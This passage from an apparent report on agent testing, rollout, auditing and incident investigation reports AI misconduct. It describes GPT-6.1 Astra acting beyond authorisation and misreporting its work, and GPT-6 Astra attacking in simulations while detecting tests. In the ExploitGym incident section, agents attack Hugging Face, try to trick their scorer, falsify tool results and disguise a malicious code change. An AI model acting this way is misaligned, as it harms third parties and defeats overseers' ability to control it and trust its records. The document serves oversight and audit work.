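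Song warns against testing only what a change was meant to affect, because the instructions in a long prompt influence one another and a repair for one case often breaks another. Rewording the agent's greeting may not justify repeating every test, but it does justify repeating the safety scenarios.

### What survives a change of model

Price alone can be a reason to change models. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores less than 0.5% below GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test and costs about a fifth as much. The shop cannot learn from that comparison whether Sol makes payments before they are approved. Song treats even a change that the provider forces on its customers as a new release, with its own manifest and tests.

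Much of the shop's evidence would still stand, because Paduraru and colleagues and others define contracts without reference to the inside of the model.

| Evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| The finance manager's rules and her verdicts on example traces | Still valid, since they record what she wants |
| Tests of the rule checker | Still valid if the trace format is the same |
| Tests of the gate with constructed calls | Still valid if the gate and the tool definitions are the same |
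| The list of who can make payments | Check again, in case the new model comes with built-in tools |
| Tests of how the payment provider handles repeated requests | Still valid |
| Tests of how the agent responds to a lost reply | Repeat |
| Violation rates, pass^k and missed confirmations | Repeat |
| The measured accuracy of the model judge | Check on a new sample, because the agent may make different mistakes |
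| Stored regression tests | Keep the inputs and repeat the runs |

The guarantee for R1 still largely holds after a model change because it depends on the gate. R3 and R4 need new tests because they depend on what the agent does after a payment or a refusal. A shop that relies more on gates and payment code for safety will therefore have less testing to repeat each time a provider retires a model.

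### Staged rollout and rollback

Simulated tools and model judges can have the same blind spots, so Song requires a live trial to confirm any improvement seen in simulation. The shop could first let the new version propose refunds while staff make the payments, then let it handle 5% of real sessions, then all of them.

Of 1,000 refund sessions a month, the 5% stage handles 50. If all 50 are clean, the violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and collecting the 300 sessions needed to bound the rate at 1% would take six months. A short stage therefore finds only common faults. The shop should decide in advance how many sessions complete a stage and which events end it early, such as a single unapproved payment.

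OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited number of organisations got it first, with paying customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links precautions to risk (Fortune, 2026).

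If a release goes wrong, the shop should restore the whole previous manifest, because restoring only the old prompt would create another untested combination. A rollback does not recover money the agent has already paid out. If the provider has withdrawn the old model or the old policy is no longer lawful, the shop cannot restore that manifest and needs a fallback that does not rely on the agent, such as sending all refunds to staff.

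### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user.

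Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports, on the first problem, that the model could carry on with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Laziness means stopping before the task is complete, so a model trained to persist may also persist past a limit. Jain said the right balance remains difficult to find.

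This is a real case of the pattern in Song's example, where performance improves on tasks but worsens on authority. Reviewers who averaged the two results could have approved the model. The second fault would also matter to the refund shop, because human review is less useful when an agent misreports its actions.

Such a judgement depends heavily on the tests, as the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's and the Institute's findings can both be true, since a model may stay within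 its limits in most tasks but break them in one kind of task.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity reports that it reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The announcement also mentioned better spreadsheets and lower costs, but these are not evidence that 6.2 stays within its scope. A company that plans to use it should look for results on the tests that stopped 6.1, then run its own tests.

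### Reviewers who work for the developer

Internal reviewers have access to documents, code and staff that outsiders usually do not. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers necessarily share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

AI developers have large sums at stake. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic differed on safety pauses while both prepared to go public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI had postponed its listing to the following year and was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

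Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such a decision alone. OpenAI cancelled the model just before its annual developer conference, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and competitors could exploit the delay. But he also mentions signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so commercial pressure does not always favour release. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's reviewers can stop a product, but not how often they approve one they should have stopped.

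Pressure can also lead a company to change its standard for release, rather than its judgement of whether a model meets that standard. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision to pause therefore no longer depends on safety evidence alone, because tests of Anthropic's own model cannot show whether a competitor is close behind. One argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to a less careful one.

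Under Song's rule, software that improves agents automatically may not change the criteria that determine its own score. The shop can apply the same rule to people. If the new version misses 2% of confirmations, the head of customer service may decide that this is acceptable, but he should record the decision as a separate, signed change to the contract, with a reason other than the failed test. The reviewer's bonus should not depend on the launch date, and she should be able to take an objection to someone above the manager who wants the release.

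## Outside audits and legal duties

The internal reviewer can take her objections to someone above the manager who wants the release, but she still works for the shop. Suppose the payment provider will let the agent keep paying refunds only if someone independent confirms that it followed R1 from January to June. The shop then has to hire an outside auditor.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. A system is accountable if someone can determine whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible if it did not. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine both. Auditing means reconstructing what happened and judging it. Even a skilled auditor cannot do this if the shop did not record approvals at the time.

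### How an audit of the refund agent would run

The auditor first agrees on the criteria with the shop and the provider. These would be the tightened version of R1, the boundary of the deployment, the dates, and what counts as an exception. He would not accept "escalate difficult cases appropriately" because it is too vague to audit.

Suppose the agent paid 6,000 refunds in those six months. The auditor can run a rule checker on all 6,000 traces. He should write his own formula for R1 from the finance manager's wording, so that he does not repeat any error in the shop's formula. He also matches the traces with the provider's ledger, starting from the ledger because a payment that bypassed the recorder has no trace.

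Checks that need human judgement require a sample. The auditor could pick 60 approvals at random and compare each with the written refund policy. If all 60 are correct, he can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of all approvals were wrong.

The auditor also has to check whether the controls worked throughout the period, not only on the day of his visit. He reads the history of changes to the gate's code, checks who held the payment key in each month, and looks for hours when the gate was off. If the shop replaced check_policy at the end of April, his sample covers two different tools. Only about 20 of the 60 approvals would come from the new one, and even if all 20 were correct, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

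Accountants often test an automated control on a single transaction of each kind. They reason that software will treat similar transactions the same way, so after that they need only confirm that nobody changed the program. The auditor can use this shortcut for the gate, which is ordinary code, but not for R3, because the model may send a confirmation in one session and omit it in the next.

At the end he issues an opinion. It is unqualified if the shop met the criteria in all material respects, qualified if it met them except for a specific problem, and adverse if the problems are widespread. If he could not get enough evidence, he declines to give an opinion. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the report. One early payment of 42 dollars would not matter in the shop's annual accounts, but the provider might consider it serious, so they should agree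 on what counts as material before the audit begins.

Accountants also distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state that the shop met the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that he found no reason to think the shop failed to meet them. Neither level corresponds to a probability, unlike the 95% in the sampling result, which accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample but not for a badly chosen criterion or an employee who lied to the auditor.

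### What carries over from accounting

The closest existing product is probably a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a service provider protects its systems and data. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

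The shop could get a clean SOC 2 report even if the agent regularly paid before approval, because its staff use strong passwords and its developers review every code change. The auditor would test the approval gate only if the shop had listed it among its controls.

| Feature | Financial audit | SOC 2, Type 2 | Audit of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting standards | Criteria published by the accounting profession | Rules that the shop wrote itself |
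| Auditor | Licensed accountant | Licensed accounting firm | No special licence |
| Independence | Law and professional rules | Professional rules | Mostly a matter of contract |
| Evidence | Mainly samples | Mainly samples | Every trace for some rules, samples for others |
| Period | Usually a year | Several months | Several months, divided wherever the deployment changed |
| Liability | Courts and regulators can penalise careless auditors | Contracts and professional discipline | Largely untested |

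Independence, sampling and testing over a period carry over to agents fairly well, but criteria, qualifications and liability still lack a settled basis. Without common criteria, two shops could both receive clean opinions even if one lets a single approval justify refunds on several orders. Nian and colleagues also leave some of this open, because their test of whether a run is auditable depends on thresholds that each deployment sets, such as the share of actions in the record. They propose an "Auditability Card", a short standard report on how a system performs on each of their five dimensions, which would let a reader compare the two shops.

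Many systems may not be ready for such an audit. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace an action to the person who authorised it, confirm that the action stayed within that authority, and contest it afterwards.

### Which laws apply to agents

None of the following laws and guidance would require the refund shop to hire an auditor.

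| Law or guidance | Whom it addresses | Outside audit | Agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Not under these articles | Yes, if the agent is high-risk, but without a list of fields for most systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | Every year from 2028 | Only indirectly |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who want its approval | Voluntary | No |
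| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Sets rules for auditors | No |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokerage firms | No | Possibly, through existing rules on records |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

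The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A refund agent for an online shop would not normally be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

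For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which fields a log must contain. An agent's log could meet the legal requirement but leave out approvals, so nobody could tell whether R1 was met. The minimum retention period could also hinder a full-year audit, because a company might lawfully have deleted the first six months of logs before the auditor arrived. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance with the Act.

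Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes two that serve Article 12, neither of which was final in June. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems, had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1, a related European standard, was open for comment.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date of the European standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European version of the international one. If both dates hold, companies will have only about six months to adapt before the first postponed duties apply. prEN 18229-1 also has the status "not harmonised", so following it does not yet give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

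### Annual audits in Illinois

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. California and New York also regulate these developers, but Cooley (2026) points out that neither requires independent audits of their compliance.

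As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law also covers developers based elsewhere if people in Illinois can use their models. A business that only uses such a model does not have to undergo the audit.

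From 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year to determine whether it has substantially complied with the Act's main safety duties. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Act covers such harm only if it arises in certain ways, including when a model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes unsupervised, or escapes control. Thousands of small unapproved refunds would fall far outside this definition.

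The audit provisions do not mention agent traces, but an auditor may need to read some. The developer's framework has to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. If the developer promises in its framework that staff will record and review everything its internal agents do, the auditor has to check that they do so, though a developer that promises less gives the auditor less to check. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

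The report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and set out the audit's methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

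The Act calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its audit provisions do not identify any standards for judging a frontier developer's safety controls. They require the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but they do not require a licence. They also set no penalty for an auditor who carelessly misses a violation.

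### California's rules for auditors

California addresses the auditors' qualifications more directly. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The bill requires applicants to describe their methods, measurements and qualifications (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses.

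No company has to hire one of these organisations. But if someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Companies therefore have some reason to commission audits, and injured customers can still argue that the audit missed the problem.

AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public register of auditors. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits covered by the law. They must give the client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law's rules. Members of the public can report misconduct. The summary also mentions exemptions for licensed accountants from some reporting and independence requirements.

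The two laws could help a company find a competent auditor. They do not tell it which agent actions to record.

### FINRA and the actions of brokers' agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Rhodes and Kang say its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, was the first to discuss supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to a legal analysis they cite, this shifts attention from the content AI systems produce to the actions those systems take.

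Rhodes and Kang connect the guidance to existing rules on supervising a firm's business and keeping its records. They think a firm should keep the whole chain of an agent's actions, not only its final output. If a broker's agent placed an order, for example, the firm would keep the client's instruction, the permission check and the order itself. This is their interpretation, and their company develops software for keeping such records. The legal duty to keep a complete trace is less certain than the practical case for keeping one.

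### Voluntary frameworks and pledges

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its auditability principle requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

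The report makes developers responsible for building logs that record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating system keeps their records consistent. Users should also be able to inspect what an agent did for them. The refund shop could give customers a simple list of the agent's steps, which would help them dispute a wrong decision. Under another principle, outside evaluators should test agents in realistic conditions before deployment.

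Bengio and colleagues find that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act as the most explicit example, but Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs, so they ask for more than that law does. They describe their work as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and no company has to follow it.

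Singapore's government has published two frameworks for agents. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that agents working together can produce unpredictable results and chains of failures. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from the Government Technology Agency, assesses a system by what it can do. Under that approach, the refund agent's ability to pay out money would matter more than the shop's choice of model.

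In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy a system. NIST's newer work on agents is mainly about security. It has asked companies for information about securing agents and plans further reports on controls for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to NIST's work on agent hijacking, tests must keep changing as new attacks appear. An auditor could use such material as criteria but would have to add business-specific rules like R1.

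AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that is not legally enforceable. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could watch controls operate from day to day, which an annual visit does not allow. But evaluators who work closely with a company's staff may find it harder to criticise them.

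### The dispute over access and independence

How much an auditor can find depends on what the company lets him examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets the auditor send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the inner workings of the model, and "outside-the-box" access adds documents, code, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

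For R1, documents and records matter more than the model's internals. Chatting with the refund agent or inspecting the model's weights would not show an auditor that a second tool can also make payments. The auditor needs the traces, the provider's ledger and the list of people and programs that hold the payment key. The shop can provide all of these even if it rents its model from another company.

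Developers can reply that wide access puts trade secrets and security at risk. Illinois tries to address this by giving the auditor access to unredacted material while letting the developer require that the auditor read it on the developer's premises and limit notes and copies. Those restrictions protect the material but make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work. The Act entitles state officials to the report only with permitted redactions. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public disclosure, which implies that they may sometimes receive one.

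A follow-up visit can matter as much as the first. OpenAI, for example, made repairs that METR and Redwood Research had not verified. The shop's contract with its auditor should therefore let him return and retest whatever he found wrong.

The other main disagreement is about money. The Illinois Act bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

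An experiment in another industry suggests that this arrangement can distort reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

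The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's safety controls. But a rule like R1 should be easy to recheck. If the shop keeps its traces so that any alteration can be detected, a second auditor can run their own checker on the same 6,000 refunds and compare the results.

Defenders of company-paid audits can answer that companies usually pay for their own financial audits too, and that many of the people who understand AI systems work for AI companies. SB 813 reflects the second point by requiring its working groups on standards to include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers bring knowledge the state may lack, but they also help shape the criteria that auditors may later apply to their employers.

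California's legislators also softened a rule about auditors who move to the companies they examine. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing the audit. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, and a general rule against interests that could impair independence.

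## Investigating an incident from the record

An auditor checks whether controls worked over a period, while an investigator starts from one event that went wrong. Suppose the refund shop compares its traces with the payment provider's ledger and finds two $60 refunds on order 2304, for which the customer paid only $60.

### From a double refund to a new rule

The shop should stop the harm before it looks for the cause, but without destroying evidence. It suspends the agent's access to issue_refund and has staff handle refunds. It then copies the traces, the ledger, the staff screen's log and the release manifest, and notes who made each copy. If the developers restarted the agent before making these copies, they might erase its stored memory.

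Next, the investigator builds a timeline and gives the source of each entry.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | check_policy approves 60 dollars | Trace |
| 10:03 | The agent calls issue_refund | Trace |
| 10:03 | The provider pays 60 dollars | Ledger |
| 10:04 | The agent receives a timeout | Trace |
| 10:05 | The agent hands the case to staff with the note "refund failed" | Trace |
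| 10:31 | An employee pays 60 dollars from the staff screen | Staff log and ledger |

The table shows what happened, but not why the agent wrote "refund failed" when a timeout leaves the outcome unknown. The tool's error message may contain the word "failed", or the prompt may tell the agent to report every error as a failure. The agent's written reasoning cannot establish the cause, so the developers can change one wording at a time, rerun the session 50 times with each version and count the false notes.

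The investigator assigns responsibility by following the chain of delegation and asking what each party was allowed to do, what it knew and what it could have prevented. The agent had an approval and paid once. The employee had authority to pay but relied on a false note. The developers wrote the error message, and the finance manager had accepted that the gate would not cover the staff screen. The shop is accountable for the loss because a model cannot be held accountable.

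The shop tells the customer and the provider about the second payment. It also searches its stored traces for other timeouts that ended in a handover, because the same note may have caused more double refunds.

Finally, the shop turns the finding into a new contract, R6. After a timeout on issue_refund, R6 requires the handover to describe the outcome as unknown and include the reference the agent sent with the payment request. In the regression test, a simulated provider pays but its reply gets lost. The developers should run the test on the old agent first. If the old agent never writes a false note, the test has not reproduced the fault.

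### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The same steps apply to a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through an internal service, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

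Two accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, a scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research covers the same joint investigation, so it does not count as a third source.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
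|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
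| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signals and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

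On 27 June, a run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigators had no mandate to check this.

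The two companies connected the events by comparing separate records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The refund shop relies on the same kind of match when it compares its trace with the provider's ledger.

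### Reviewing 70,000 messages

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which they reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read.

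They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert someone. For each section of a transcript, the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote summaries. The investigators also read selected passages themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

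Checking whether the records were complete proved as important as reading them. The investigators initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify who had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

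OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could identify a likely author for 99. The larger set also changed their findings, since they learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool results in the transcripts.

The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from neighbouring known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. Recording the time of every action makes this estimation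 unnecessary.

The model also made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had deliberately written an innocent description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

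### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's report similarly describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives in each agent's written reasoning and could give an agent more than one label. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89, so these labels barely separate the two explanations. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

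The 60% figure is a rough estimate. The investigators did not inspect these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want another run's transcript because it could reveal how the scorer judged that run. The sample also came from a single hour, and many agents had no clear plan beyond hoping to find something useful.

Other facts support their reading. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. They did not use this method because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Information about the scorer might have helped them avoid rejection, but stolen answers would not have.

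The two explanations call for different fixes. Protecting the answers better would help against agents that want to steal them, but it would not stop agents that want to deceive the scorer. In both accounts, impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Removing such tasks would take away a reason to cheat, whichever motive was stronger.

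### What was missing, and where the accounts differ

The sharpest disagreement is over whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts they received, about 7%. All were small and obvious tests, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. Neither account explains the difference, which may depend on which logs each describes. An investigator would need to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not alter.

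Both accounts report little evidence that agents tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. Wijk and colleagues base this finding largely on the same model's search of the transcripts.

The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some messages went through other channels, and some transcripts had gaps or ended early. A large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of the compromised service. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but the investigators did not examine it.

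The investigators could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant the investigators could not change one condition, for example by removing the impossible tasks, and see whether the model still attacked.

OpenAI supplies most of the evidence on deeper causes. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the model's training runs. The joint investigation did not cover training, the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes.

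Responsibility is also harder to trace here than in the refund shop. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But that agent had no authority to delegate. The test instructions allowed each agent to attack only its own target, in a specified way, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Another agent's instructions help explain an agent's actions, but they do not authorise them. People at OpenAI decided to run the test, let it continue on 27 June and restart it on 7 July.

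OpenAI turned part of its findings into a regression test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This supports a claim about the model with those instructions and software, not about the same model in a bare research environment.

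### Finding the responsible agent and step automatically

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent caused a failed run, and at which step. Computer scientists usually define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. For order 2304, that step is probably the note at 10:05, because an employee who read "outcome unknown" there would have checked the ledger before paying.

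Early results were poor. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time. AgentRx checks each step against a list of constraints, then gives any violations to a model judge as evidence. In its developers' tests on 115 failures that people had labelled, it located the decisive step more often than earlier methods.

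In the more recent Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simpler task, tracing 100 messages to their source, and it found the exact action for 93 of them. This task is simpler because it only requires finding a matching record, whereas finding which message caused the attack requires judging what would have happened without it. An investigator can use a model to shorten the list of suspicious steps, then correct each remaining one in a simulation and rerun the steps after it several times. If the failure becomes much rarer, the corrected step probably contributed to it.

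### How quickly those affected find out

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link, nine days after the first compromise. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice the next day and updated it as the investigation went on. The delay came almost entirely from OpenAI's failure to recognise what had happened. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion by itself and cut off the attackers a week before it learned who they were.

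The Australian Medicare portal case moved more slowly. The access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access. Better monitoring could have shortened the time to discovery, but another 10 to 40 days passed between discovery and notice.

The first account in an early notice may be wrong. The refund shop can limit that risk by separating established facts from open questions. For example, it could tell the customer on the first day that two payments had gone out, and explain the cause later. A party that knows about an intrusion can change its passwords and preserve its own logs before anyone has worked out the motive.

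### What aviation adds

Aviation has a long-established way of investigating accidents. Large passenger aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the law limits who may use or publish the recordings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts but do not write the conclusions. Under international rules, investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Reports and recommendations are public so that other airlines can correct the same fault.

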